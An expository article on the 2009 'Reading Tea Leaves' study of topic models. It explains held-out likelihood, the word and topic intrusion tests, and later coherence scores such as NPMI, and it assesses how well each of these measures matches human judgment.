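# "Reading Tea Leaves" (2009): Do Topic Models That Predict Text Better Make More Sense to People?

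## What is a topic model, and what does held-out likelihood measure?

A topic model is a statistical model that finds recurring themes in a large collection of documents. It uses only which words appear together in which documents, so no one has to specify the themes or label the documents beforehand. Researchers use topic models to browse and summarise archives, and to trace how a field's interests have changed over decades.

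All of these uses depend on people understanding the themes. Yet for years researchers judged topic models mainly by how well the models predicted unseen text. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) compared prediction scores with human judgments and found that the themes from models that predicted better were often no easier for people to understand, and sometimes harder.

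### Topics and topic proportions

A topic is a probability distribution over words: each word in the vocabulary gets a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A vocabulary runs to thousands of words, so people usually look only at the five to ten most probable. Chang and colleagues fitted a model with fifty topics to articles from the New York Times, and three of the topics begin like this:

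- computer, technology, system, service, site, phone, internet, machine
- sell, sale, store, product, business, advertising, market, consumer
- play, film, movie, theater, production, star, director, stage

The model supplies no names. A reader looks at the lists and thinks "technology", "commerce", "film and theatre".

The model also outputs topic proportions for each document, meaning the share of each topic in it. One of the Times articles, headlined "Forget the Bootleg, Just Download the Movie Legally", probably draws on film and technology, and perhaps some commerce.

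A topic model connects topics to documents through a deliberately simplified account of writing. Each word of a document is produced by picking a topic at random according to the document's proportions, then picking a word at random from that topic. In an invented example, an article is 70% film and 30% technology, and "movie" has probability 0.02 in the film topic and 0.001 in the technology topic. The chance that any given word of the article is "movie" is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0143. The model ignores word order, which Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A correlated topic model of Science*, concede is "linguistically simplistic" but regard as essential for efficient algorithms. Fitting a topic model reverses the process. An algorithm starts with only the words and searches for topics and proportions that make those words probable.

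### What the models assume about proportions

The 2009 study compared three models that tell this same story and differ in what they assume about the proportions.

Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), which Hofmann (1999) set out in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis*, gives each document its own topic proportions. It assumes nothing about them, so nothing ties one document's proportions to another's. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) point out in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* that a pLSI model with K topics, V words in the vocabulary and M training documents has KV + KM parameters. For the Associated Press newswire collection in their paper, which has a vocabulary of 23,075 words, a 100-topic model needs about 2.3 million parameters for the topics and roughly 1.5 million more for the proportions of some 14,700 training articles. With so many parameters, pLSI can easily overfit its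 training data. It also doesn't define topic proportions for documents outside the training set.

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the model that Blei and colleagues proposed instead, treats each document's proportions as a random draw from one Dirichlet distribution, which is the same for the whole collection. The Dirichlet is a standard distribution over sets of shares that sum to one. Its density is proportional to the product of the terms $\theta_k^{\alpha_k-1}$, where $\theta_k$ is the share of topic k and $\alpha_k$ is a positive number that governs how the shares spread. If every $\alpha_k$ equals 1, all mixtures are equally likely. Values below 1 favour documents that concentrate on a few topics. LDA needs only K parameters for the proportions, however many documents there are, and it can handle a new document because that document's proportions come from the same distribution.

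The Dirichlet, though, makes an article's topic shares nearly independent apart from the need to sum to one, so a large share for genetics carries almost no information about whether disease comes up too. This is plainly wrong for the journal *Science*, whose archive Blei and Lafferty were studying, because an article on genetics is far more likely to touch on disease than on X-ray astronomy. Their correlated topic model (CTM) draws one real number per topic from a multivariate normal distribution, exponentiates the numbers, and divides each by the total to get shares, which then follow a logistic normal distribution. The covariance matrix of the multivariate normal describes which topics tend to go together.

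### The score

To compare such models, researchers set aside part of the collection, commonly 10 or 20% of the documents, and fit each model to the rest. They then compute how probable the fitted model makes the words of the documents it has not seen. This is the held-out likelihood. A product of thousands of small probabilities is an awkward number, so the usual form is an average logarithm per word. For one document it is

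$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\phi_k(w_n)\right)$$

Here N is the number of words in the document, $w_n$ is the nth of them, K is the number of topics, $\theta_k$ is the share of topic k in this document, and $\phi_k(w)$ is the probability of word w in topic k. The inner sum is the calculation above for "movie". The value for a whole test set is the sum of the logarithms over all documents, each with its own topic proportions, divided by the total number of words.

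Many papers instead report perplexity, which gives the same information on another scale. Perplexity is exp(−L), the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words, so lower is better. If a model gave every word a probability of 1/1000, L would be about −6.9 and the perplexity would be 1,000, which is why Blei and Lafferty describe perplexity as an effective number of equally likely words. Raising L by 0.1 cuts perplexity by about 10%.

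The formula requires a document's topic proportions, which are unknown for a new document. The simplest solution is to estimate them from the document's own words, and Chang and colleagues used such point estimates. Blei and colleagues had objected that this gives pLSI an unfair advantage, since it refits K−1 numbers to the same text being scored. When they reused the proportions of the training documents instead, pLSI's perplexity on the newswire articles rose from 7,052 with two topics to about 17 million with a hundred. A stricter variant estimates the proportions from the first half of a document and scores only the second half.

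The alternative is to average over all possible proportions, weighted by the prior, but nobody can compute that average exactly. Wallach, Murray and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models*, tested the usual approximations and found them unlikely to be accurate. In the workshop slides *topic modeling* (2009), Wallach describes one of these, the harmonic mean method, as "Known to overestimate, used anyway". Smoothing also affects the score. Asuncion, Welling and colleagues (2009), in *On Smoothing and Inference for Topic Models*, traced much of the reported difference in perplexity between fitting algorithms to the settings of two smoothing parameters.

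### Why the field relied on it

Held-out likelihood is appealing because it doesn't require a correct list of topics, which nobody has for twenty years of newspaper articles. It can rank pLSI against CTM, or fifty topics against a hundred, provided that the vocabulary and the test documents are the same. Wallach and colleagues wanted this kind of "universal method", one that did not depend on any particular application, and Hofmann had already called likelihood, or equivalently perplexity, "crucial in assessing the quality of a model".

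Blei and Lafferty used held-out likelihood to compare two topic models, LDA and CTM, on 1,452 *Science* articles from 1960. LDA's held-out likelihood peaked near 30 topics and CTM's near 90, and CTM predicted better throughout. They concluded that CTM fits better and supports more topics. The results are good evidence for this as a claim about prediction, but they don't show whether a person could tell the 90 topics apart.

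Some papers also tested their models on an outside task. Blei and colleagues replaced the individual words of Reuters news stories with the output of a fifty-topic LDA model, which cut the number of input features by 99.6%. A classifier did about as well as before or slightly better. This is good evidence that the topic proportions carry information, though it tests their usefulness to a classifier rather than to a person.

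Papers mostly offered examples as evidence that topics mean something to people. Hofmann fitted 128 topics to 1,568 abstracts about clustering and printed eight of them, in pairs chosen to show one word used in two senses. For example, "segment" appears with image, texture and colour in one list and with speaker and speech in another. Blei and colleagues printed four topics out of a hundred, labelled them "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education", and wrote that the topics seemed to capture some of the underlying subjects, as they had hoped. The "Education" list starts with school, students, schools, education and teachers, but further down it contains Haiti and the names of two Haitian politicians, Manigat and Namphy. In an earlier footnote, they disclaim any "epistemological claims" about topics beyond their use in representing probability distributions, which seems a little inconsistent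 with the labels. Blei and Lafferty say they removed rare and non-topical topics by hand from their published map of *Science* to save space.

A few chosen examples cannot establish how good a model's typical topic is, or which of two models has better topics, though presenting them is not dishonest. Chang and colleagues' conference slides reproduce showcase topics from five earlier papers, right after a slide on held-out likelihood captioned "Measures predictive power, not latent structure".

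### How two models can tie when only one is readable

You can see the reason for that caption in the formula. The score depends on the topics only through the inner sum, which blends them according to the proportions, whereas a reader sees each topic separately.

In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of eight words and two separate topics, animals and food. A second model mixes these topics, so its topic M1 is 60% animals and 40% food, and its topic M2 is 40% animals and 60% food.

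| Word | Animals | Food | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | .40 | 0 | .24 | .16 |
| cat | .30 | 0 | .18 | .12 |
| horse | .20 | 0 | .12 | .08 |
| cow | .10 | 0 | .06 | .04 |
| apple | 0 | .50 | .20 | .30 |
| bread | 0 | .25 | .10 | .15 |
| rice | 0 | .15 | .06 | .09 |
| soup | 0 | .10 | .04 | .06 |

The first model's word lists are "dog, cat, horse, cow" and "apple, bread, rice, soup". The second model's are "dog, apple, cat, horse, bread" and "apple, dog, bread, cat, rice", and a reader would struggle to name either list or say how the two differ.

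If 55% of a document's words are about animals, the clean model fits it with proportions of .55 and .45, so "dog" gets probability .55 × .40 = .22. The stirred model fits it with .75 of M1 and .25 of M2, so "dog" gets .75 × .24 + .25 × .16 = .22. Each of the other seven words also has the same probability under both models. For a document with an animal share of *a*, the stirred model uses a share of 5*a* − 2 for M1, which is a valid proportion when *a* is between .4 and .6. Both models give every document in this range the same likelihood. For an evenly split document whose words occur at the expected rates, both have a perplexity of 6.9.

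This also happens with larger numbers. Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, describe the general case geometrically. Each document is a point in the space of word distributions, and the topics are the corners of a shape that encloses all the points. Usually, many different shapes can enclose the same points. Without some further constraint, they write, a topic model is "almost always non-identifiable", meaning that the documents' word distributions do not determine which topics produced them.

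One possible constraint is that each topic must have an anchor word, a word that occurs in no other topic. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) suggests "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance. The clean topics meet this condition, but the stirred topics, M1 and M2, don't, because every word has some probability in both. Chen and colleagues object that real topics often share keywords, and they prefer to choose the most compact shape that still encloses the documents. If the documents in the toy collection range from 40% to 60% animals, the most compact choice is the unreadable pair, M1 and M2.

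The exact tie also depends on fitting the proportions to each document. If we instead average over all proportions, counting each as equally likely, the clean model's probability is spread across documents with anywhere from 0 to 100% animals, while the stirred model's is confined to those with 40 to 60%. A long document in the middle of that narrower range is then up to five times as probable under the stirred model. The difference per word is tiny (about 0.008 in L for a document of 200 words), but it favours the model a reader would find worse.

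The clean model does better on documents outside the range. For a document that is 90% animals, the stirred model's closest match is M1 alone, which is 60% animals. This lowers L by 0.23 on average, making perplexity about 25% higher than the clean model's. For a document that is 70% animals, perplexity is only about 2% higher. Likelihood can therefore reflect the quality of topics. If a collection has plenty of single-subject documents, its likelihood will be higher under the clean pair, sometimes much higher, because those documents are hard to predict from stirred topics. But likelihood doesn't directly measure whether a person can understand a topic's list of words.

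## How did the 2009 study test human understanding of topics, and what did it find?

Chang and colleagues measured people's understanding directly, using small puzzles with a right answer rather than asking for opinions on how much sense a topic makes. In each puzzle, a judge has to find the one item that doesn't belong with the others, which the model has grouped together. If the model's grouping makes sense to people, the foreign item should be easy to spot.

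### Word intrusion

The researchers build each puzzle from a topic's five most probable words and one intruder. They draw the intruder at random from words that have a low probability in that topic and a high probability in another. They shuffle the six words, and the judge clicks on the one that seems out of place. A judge who guesses has a one-in-six chance of being right.

The intruder has to be improbable in the topic being tested but probable in another. If it were also probable in the tested topic, it might really belong there, and a judge who overlooked it wouldn't be wrong. Judges could reject a word that was improbable in every topic just because it was rare, without noticing what the other five words have in common.

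In the paper's example, "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" as the word that doesn't belong because the others are all animals. The words in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" have no clear connection, so people choose more or less at random.

The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of judges who find the true intruder:

$$\text{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega)$$

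Here S is the number of judges, $i_s$ is the word that judge s picks, $\omega$ is the true intruder, and the bold 1 equals one if $i_s$ matches $\omega$ and zero if it doesn't. If six of eight judges find the intruder, model precision is 0.75.

### Topic intrusion

A model can have readable topics and still assign them to the wrong documents. To test for this, Chang and colleagues show the judge a document's title and first 500 characters, along with four topics, each shown as a list of its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in that document. The other is an intruder, drawn at random from the topics with low shares. The judge has to identify the intruder, and a random guess is right one time in four.

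The score here is the topic log odds, which takes account of how bad a mistake is:

$$\text{TLO} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log\theta_{*}-\log\theta_{j_s}\right)$$

$\theta_*$ is the share of the document that the model assigns to the true intruder, and $\theta_{j_s}$ is the share it assigns to the topic that judge s picked. In the example on Chang and colleagues' slides, the intruder has a share of .05. A judge who finds it scores log(.05/.05) = 0, the best possible score. Picking a topic with a share of .15 scores log(.05/.15) = −1.1, and picking one with a share of .5 scores −2.3. A judge who mistakes the document's main topic for the intruder therefore scores lower than one who picks a minor topic.

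### The experiment

The researchers used 8,447 New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns because the puzzles in early trials had required "too much encyclopedic knowledge", so the results apply to topics without names of people or places. They held out 20% of the documents and fitted nine models to the rest of each collection, using pLSI, LDA and CTM with 50, 100 and 150 topics each.

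The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned 7 to 15 cents per set of ten puzzles. According to the slides, eight workers judged each of 50 topics and 100 documents per fitted model, which comes to 7,200 answers for word intrusion and 14,400 for topic intrusion. But Lau, Newman and Baldwin, who reused the data in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (2014), count 900 topics per collection, which would be every topic of every model. They also note that the eight judges of a topic saw slightly different versions of it. Later work found that eight judges per topic were too few.

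After answering, workers could look up the "correct" answer, which the site presented as another user's response. This could have taught them to choose answers that matched the model, but Chang and colleagues saw no such bias in small experiments.

### Prediction against judgment

For each fitted model, the table gives the held-out log likelihood per word (higher is better), followed by the predictive rank (lower is better). To compute the predictive rank, the researchers use the model to sort the whole vocabulary by how probable each word is in a document, then average the positions of the words that actually occur there.

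| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 50 | −7.3214 / 784 | −7.3335 / 789 | −7.3384 / 796 |
| New York Times | 100 | −7.2761 / 778 | −7.2647 / 762 | −7.2834 / 785 |
| New York Times | 150 | −7.2477 / 777 | −7.2467 / 756 | −7.2382 / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.5257 / 962 | −7.5332 / 937 | −7.5378 / 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4629 / 936 | −7.4385 / 880 | −7.4748 / 952 |
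| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4266 / 930 | −7.3872 / 852 | −7.4355 / 945 |

CTM had its clearest lead in predicting text on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where LDA's perplexity was about 4% higher. But CTM did worst with the human judges. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and both LDA and pLSI generally beat CTM on topic log odds.

All the models still did far better than guessing, with average model precision roughly between .65 and .80, compared with .17 for chance. Chang and colleagues took this as support for using topics to explore document collections, a conclusion I think most readers of the paper remember less well than they should.

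Scores for individual topics also varied widely around the averages. Among LDA's fifty New York Times topics, "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting" was one of the easiest for judges. For "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own top words. Model precision for that topic was therefore at most one in eight, which is worse than guessing, even though four of its five words plainly belong together.

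Topic log odds also varied between documents. The Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored near the top because it has one clear subject. "Book" scored near the bottom because it touches on history, science and commerce, and judges disagreed with the model about which topics fit.

Chang and colleagues suggest several explanations. CTM looks for topics that tend to occur together, so an intruder may come from a closely related topic and be hard to tell apart from the real words. pLSI's precision fell as the number of topics grew, possibly because of overfitting. More generally, they think finer-grained topics are less useful to people. Words with several meanings may also contribute, since precision was somewhat lower for topics whose words have more senses in the lexical database WordNet (a rank correlation of −0.235).

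### How strong is the evidence?

CTM's advantage in prediction is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. It leads on predictive rank in five of the six comparisons, but on log likelihood in only three. With 50 topics, LDA has the higher likelihood on both collections, so a poor score for CTM on the human tests there would be consistent with its lower likelihood. Some gaps are also tiny, such as CTM's 0.001 lead over LDA on the Times with 150 topics, and Wallach and colleagues had just shown that common estimates of held-out probability can be unreliable.

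The paper's key figure plots human scores against likelihood and draws a regression line for each model on each collection. Most of the lines slope downwards, but each is fitted to three points, which are the same model with 50, 100 and 150 topics. Likelihood always rises with the number of topics, so the figure cannot separate the effect of better prediction from that of more topics. Going from 50 to 150 topics raises the log likelihood by .07 to .15, whereas the choice of model at a fixed number of topics changes it by less than .05. Even if human scores were unrelated to likelihood, a line through three points would slope down about half the time.

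If CTM's intruders are harder to spot because its topics are related, its low precision is weak evidence about whether those topics are readable. Lau and colleagues found puzzles with this problem. In "composer, singer, jazz, music, opera, piano", the intruder was "singer", and only 63% of judges found it. Puzzles can also be too easy. Every judge found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", though other people rated the topic as close to meaningless.

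Lau and colleagues removed the intruders and asked new workers to rate the same topics on a three-point scale. For single topics, the ratings agreed only moderately with model precision (correlations of about .65). When both measures were averaged for each of the nine models, the correlations rose to .90 on Wikipedia and .92 on the Times. Since ratings made without intruders tracked the models' average precision this closely, confusable intruders are unlikely to account for all of CTM's deficit.

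Topic log odds is the weaker of the two measures. It barely changes with the number of topics for LDA and pLSI, so the negative relation with likelihood appears only for CTM. The score also depends on how extreme a model's proportions are. If a judge wrongly picks a topic with a share of .15, the score is log(.05/.15) = −1.1 when the true intruder has a share of .05, but log(.001/.15) = −5.0 when its share is .001.

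This could have hurt CTM in particular. Chang and colleagues smoothed LDA and pLSI, in effect adding one imaginary word per topic to every document, which keeps any topic's share from getting very close to zero. CTM's shares have no such lower limit. The proportion of judges who found the intruding topic would show whether this matters, but the paper reports only the log odds.

*An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2017) showed the flaw in topic log odds by testing a model that gives every document nearly equal shares of all topics. The model's log odds were almost perfect, at −0.12 on Associated Press news and −0.10 on the British National Corpus, a mixed collection of books, journals and letters. Yet judges found its intruders only 39% and 48% of the time, respectively. They found LDA's intruders 84% and 66% of the time, even though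 its log odds were worse (−0.78 and −1.84).

### Two versions of the finding

The 2009 results show that higher likelihood doesn't guarantee more understandable topics. A few clear counterexamples are enough to establish this, and CTM on Wikipedia provides them. The results give far less support to the stronger claim that models with higher likelihood tend to have less understandable topics. Showing that would take many models that differ in likelihood but have the same number of topics.

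Chang and colleagues make a weaker and a stronger claim about how likelihood relates to topic quality. In the abstract, they write that models with better likelihood "may infer less semantically meaningful topics", and in their slides they say only that higher likelihood is not the same as higher interpretability. But in the paper's discussion, they state that traditional metrics are "negatively correlated" with their measures of topic quality, without giving a coefficient.

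Later researchers have often repeated the stronger version. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (2012) cites the study for a negative correlation between likelihood and human judgments. Lau and colleagues, Lund, Armstrong and colleagues in *Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019, co-written by Boyd-Graber), and *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) cite it for a negative correlation between *perplexity* and human judgment. Taken literally, that reverses the finding, because lower perplexity is better and a negative correlation would mean that better predictors have more understandable topics. *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (2020) is more careful and says only that lower perplexity does not necessarily go with interpretability.

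### Later tests

Chang and colleagues left the influence of fitting methods and settings to future work. Direct tests need human judges, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) describes human evaluation of topic models as still scarce compared with automated scores.

Bhatia and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. They fitted five models with 100 topics each, using a different implementation of LDA, and ran the topic intrusion test on 100 documents per collection. On Associated Press news, judges found LDA's intruders more often than CTM's (84% against 64%). On the British National Corpus, the two tied at 66%. CTM's disadvantage therefore depends on the collection or the settings. They didn't measure perplexity, so we can't tell from their study how prediction relates to these results.

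*Have you tried Neural Topic Models?* (Bennett, Misra and Than, 2021) measured both on about 970,000 tweets about COVID-19. It compared a hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP) with three versions of the embedded topic model (ETM). HDP is a relative of LDA that infers the number of topics from the data. ETM uses a neural network and represents words and topics as vectors. Judges saw two lists of five words and said whether both came from the same topic, so a guess would be right half the time.

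| Model | Perplexity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| HDP | 7,875 | 81% |
| ETM | 2,831 | 73% |
| ETM with pretrained word vectors | 2,755 | 86% |
| ETM with pretrained word vectors and a penalty for similar topics | 2,313 | 88% |

The best predictor also did best with the judges, the opposite of what we would expect if the stronger claim were true. HDP was an exception. It predicted worst but scored eight points higher with the judges than the basic ETM, though with 100 pairs per model that difference could easily be chance. Perplexities from such different models are also hard to compare because, as *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) points out, researchers compute likelihood in inconsistent ways. This is less of a problem among the three versions of ETM, where human scores rise as perplexity falls.

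This is still a small test, and the three authors did the judging themselves. They had tuned every model on perplexity, computed coherence and topic diversity together. Models also score higher on this task when their topics differ from one another, which word intrusion measures less directly. The basic ETM produced many near-duplicate topics, which probably explains much of its low score.

*Personalized insights into liver disease management* reports a looser agreement between perplexity and human judgment. For patients' messages in online consultations, perplexity fell by 42.3% between 5 and 10 topics and by less than 5% per step after that. A panel of experts also favoured 10 topics, rating them 4.2 out of 5. But perplexity was still improving slightly beyond 10, so the two agree only if one stops adding topics once the gains become small.

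Other researchers have varied the balance between prediction and topic quality within a single model. In *Continual Neural Topic Model* (2025), one setting controls this trade-off. On two collections of scientific papers, a value of .90 gave high topic quality but poor prediction, and .10 gave the reverse. Ding, Nallapati and Xiang (2018), in *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling*, added coherence to the training objective and got much more coherent topics at a similar perplexity, so topics can improve without making prediction much worse. Both studies measured topic quality with computed scores instead of human judges, so their results are evidence about human understanding only to the extent that those scores reflect it.

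## Can a computed score replace human judges of topics?

Chang and colleagues ended their 2009 paper by suggesting that researchers could build models to maximise people's understanding of topics, either by using human judgments during fitting or by computing a substitute for them. Other researchers soon developed such substitutes, now called coherence scores. Words about the same subject tend to occur near each other, so a computer can score a topic by counting how often its top words appear together in a large body of text.

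### Counting words that occur together

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) wanted a computed score for topic models like those used in machine translation, which agreed well with people's judgments and so let researchers compare many systems cheaply. They fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books and asked people to rate the topics on a three-point scale. Every judge gave the top rating to "space, earth, moon, science, scientist, light, nasa, mission, planet, mars" and the bottom rating to "king, bond, berry, bill, ray, rate, james, treas, byrd, key".

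They then tried to predict the ratings from WordNet, Wikipedia and Google searches. One of the simplest methods was among the best. It slides a ten-word window across the English Wikipedia, about a billion words, and counts how often each word and each pair of words falls inside the window. These counts give the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a pair:

$$\text{PMI}(w_i,w_j)=\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}$$

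If two words occur independently of each other, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is zero. A topic's ten top words make 45 pairs, and its score is the mean or median of their PMIs. On the news topics, the median had a rank correlation of .78 with the human ratings, almost the same as the .79 between the judges. The best WordNet method reached only .38. Counting how many topic words appeared in the titles of the first 100 Google results did slightly better than PMI, at .80, but search results change from month to month, so this score is hard to reproduce.

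In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (2011), Mimno, Wallach and colleagues proposed a score that uses only the documents the model was fitted to. For each pair of a topic's top words, it estimates the probability that a document with the higher-ranked word also contains the lower-ranked one, then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. They also changed the fitting algorithm so that words that often occur together raise each other's probability in a topic, and the resulting topics scored higher than LDA's.

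### NPMI and rare words

PMI has a known bias towards rare words. To reduce it, Lau and colleagues divided the PMI of each pair by the negative logarithm of the pair's joint probability. The result is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), now the most widely used coherence score:

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

It runs from −1 for words that never occur together, through 0 for independent words, to 1 for words that occur only together. Here are two invented pairs:

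| | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each word | .01 | .0001 |
| Probability of both together | .002 | .00002 |
| Chance of one word, given the other | .2 | .2 |
| PMI | 3.00 | 7.60 |
| NPMI | 3.00 / 6.21 = .48 | 7.60 / 10.82 = .70 |

In both pairs, when either word occurs, there is a 20% chance that the other does too, yet the rare pair has more than twice the PMI. Normalising narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and if the words became rarer still while the 20% stayed fixed, NPMI would approach 1. The score from Mimno and colleagues would be the same for both pairs, because it depends only on the 20%.

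The correction helps with real topics. Raters gave full marks to "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and to "album, band, music, release, song", whose words are much more common in Wikipedia. With both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Lau and colleagues got PMIs of .61 and .37 for the two topics, but NPMIs of .59 and .56.

### How closely NPMI matched people

Lau and colleagues tested NPMI on the topics and answers from the 2009 study and on new ratings they had collected for the same topics. The table gives the correlations they found when they scored Wikipedia topics using Wikipedia text and news topics using news text.

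| Comparison | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and word intrusion, averages of nine models | .93 | .87 |
| NPMI and word intrusion, single topics | .56 | .63 |
| NPMI and ratings, averages of nine models | .90 | .98 |
| NPMI and ratings, single topics | .64 | .74 |
| Two halves of the judges in word intrusion, single topics | .74 | .77 |
| One rater and the average of the others, single topics | .62 | .63 |

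The correlations for whole models are high because averaging 50 or more topics largely cancels out the errors for individual topics. These correlations also come from only nine models in three families. With nine models, a correlation of .87 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of about .5 to .97.

For single topics, NPMI predicted the average rating at least as well as one human rater did, but it was clearly worse than people at predicting word intrusion. There is therefore less reason to trust NPMI for discarding bad topics from one model than for comparing two models of the kind tested in 2009.

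Lau and colleagues also automated the word intrusion test itself. They trained a ranking model to pick the intruder using statistics on how often the six words occur together. No one had to label any examples, because a program inserted each intruder and the correct answer was therefore already known. The ranking model's average success rates for the nine topic models correlated with people's at .95 on Wikipedia and .91 on news, but for single topics the correlations were only about .6.

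Bhatia and colleagues did the same for topic intrusion. Their program treats each topic's top words as a search query, measures how well the document matches it, and combines this with counts of how often the words appear in the same document. Across five models, its success rates correlated with people's at .88 on Associated Press news and .87 on the British National Corpus.

### Two human tests that disagree

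A computed score can't match both human tests perfectly, because the two tests sometimes score the same topic differently. Lau and colleagues looked at the topics where the two scores differed most. For "song, actor, clown, play, role, theatre", only half the judges found the planted intruder, because "clown" seemed odd enough that others chose it instead. With the intruder removed, raters gave the topic full marks. In "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder", judges were drawn to "loch" and only a quarter found the intruder, but the topic's rating was .94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

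One stray word among the top five can ruin a topic's result in word intrusion, as "taxis" did in the 2009 study, while barely affecting its rating. Which result matters more depends on the use. A historian who wants to label a topic "theatre" can ignore the stray word "clown", but it would affect a program that uses all the top words to search for documents.

### When the score becomes the target

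Researchers soon began trying to maximise coherence scores, as the 2009 paper had proposed. In *Improving Topic Coherence with Regularized Topic Models*, Newman and colleagues (2011) used word patterns from outside text to guide the fitting of topic models, and reported more coherent and interpretable topics across thirteen datasets. Ding and colleagues later added coherence directly to the training objective of a neural model.

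Once people aim at a measure, it stops measuring well, a danger known as Goodhart's law. Bhatia and colleagues showed how this could happen by deliberately building a poor topic model with coherent topics. They sorted words into 100 clusters by the similarity of their word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. This gave topics such as "prohibited, forbid, prohibiting, prohibits, violated". The clusters had the highest NPMI of the five models on both collections, .18 and .17 against .16 and .14 for LDA, but they described the documents poorly. When people saw a document with the topic that each model ranked highest for it, and rated the match from 0 to 3, the clusters averaged .41 and .66, while LDA averaged 1.26 and 1.01.

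Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, including Boyd-Graber of the 2009 study, then reviewed 40 papers that presented neural topic models and claimed better coherence than earlier models (*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, 2021). None included a systematic human evaluation. Three in four didn't explicitly name the reference text for their coherence score, and several counted words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a version of NPMI that no one had checked against human judgments.

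Every claim of better coherence in these papers assumed that the agreement between scores and human judges found for pLSI, LDA and CTM would hold for neural models. Hoyle and colleagues tested this with LDA and two neural models, ETM and the Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE), on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. For each model, they tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI. A statistical power calculation showed that reliably detecting differences between models required at least 15 judges per topic, while the 2009 data had eight.

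D-VAE was the clear winner on NPMI, and LDA came second. When people judged the topics, D-VAE did better on word intrusion and LDA did better on ratings, but all the averages were close, at .7 to .8 for intrusion and 2.5 to 2.8 out of 3 for ratings. For single topics, the rank correlations between NPMI and human judgments ranged from .17 to .48, depending on the task, the collection and the reference text.

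To find out how often a score would mislead someone choosing a model, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from their pool and treated them as the output of two models. They checked whether each score differed significantly between the two sets, and whether people's answers did too. Even in the best case, which came from C_V, a coherence score that combines NPMI values from a wider window of 110 words, about a fifth of the significant differences in the score did not appear in people's answers. For NPMI, the share was between 31% and 48%.

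Part of the explanation is that topics with higher scores tended to contain words that fewer judges knew (a correlation of −.29). Judges knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. One of D-VAE's best topics by NPMI was "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", at .456, while LDA's "station, line, bridge, railway, trains" scored .274. We would expect this from the arithmetic of rare pairs above. The LDA topic "city, mayor, state, new_york, new_york_city, officials, county, yesterday, governor" had an NPMI of only .09, yet every judge found its intruder.

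An obscure topic can still be good, and a mycologist would easily understand the one about spores. When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, though the computed scores still exaggerated the differences between models. Human tests can also underrate good topics. Only 23% of judges found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market", which makes sense to anyone who knows that the Times prints property listings.

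It is less certain that Goodhart's law explains these results. Hoyle and colleagues point out that word vectors carry much the same information as PMI, so a model that uses them could produce high-scoring topics without describing the collection well. That is plausible, and the word clusters of Bhatia and colleagues are an example. But ETM, which uses word vectors, came last on NPMI in Hoyle and colleagues' own experiment. There is stronger evidence that a score checked on one kind of model can fail on another.

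### Specialised collections

The early checks also relied mostly on general text, such as news and encyclopedia articles. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, used tweets about Australian politics. They had four experts write a label for each of 390 topics, or "NA" if they couldn't, instead of asking whether the topic looked coherent. None of the coherence scores they tested correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic, or with how much their labels agreed. The experts could not label "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", although it ranked ninth of 60 by NPMI.

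Even a topic that is easy to label can mislead. The experts read "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation" as gun control, but the tweets with the largest shares of this topic were about a law on foreign interference. The scores also conflicted on how many topics to use. For one set of tweets, NPMI was highest at 60 topics when Doogan and Buntine took the word counts from Wikipedia, and at 10 when they took them from Australian news. Tweets are a demanding test because they are short and full of slang, and a count from zero to four is a coarse measure of whether people can label a topic.

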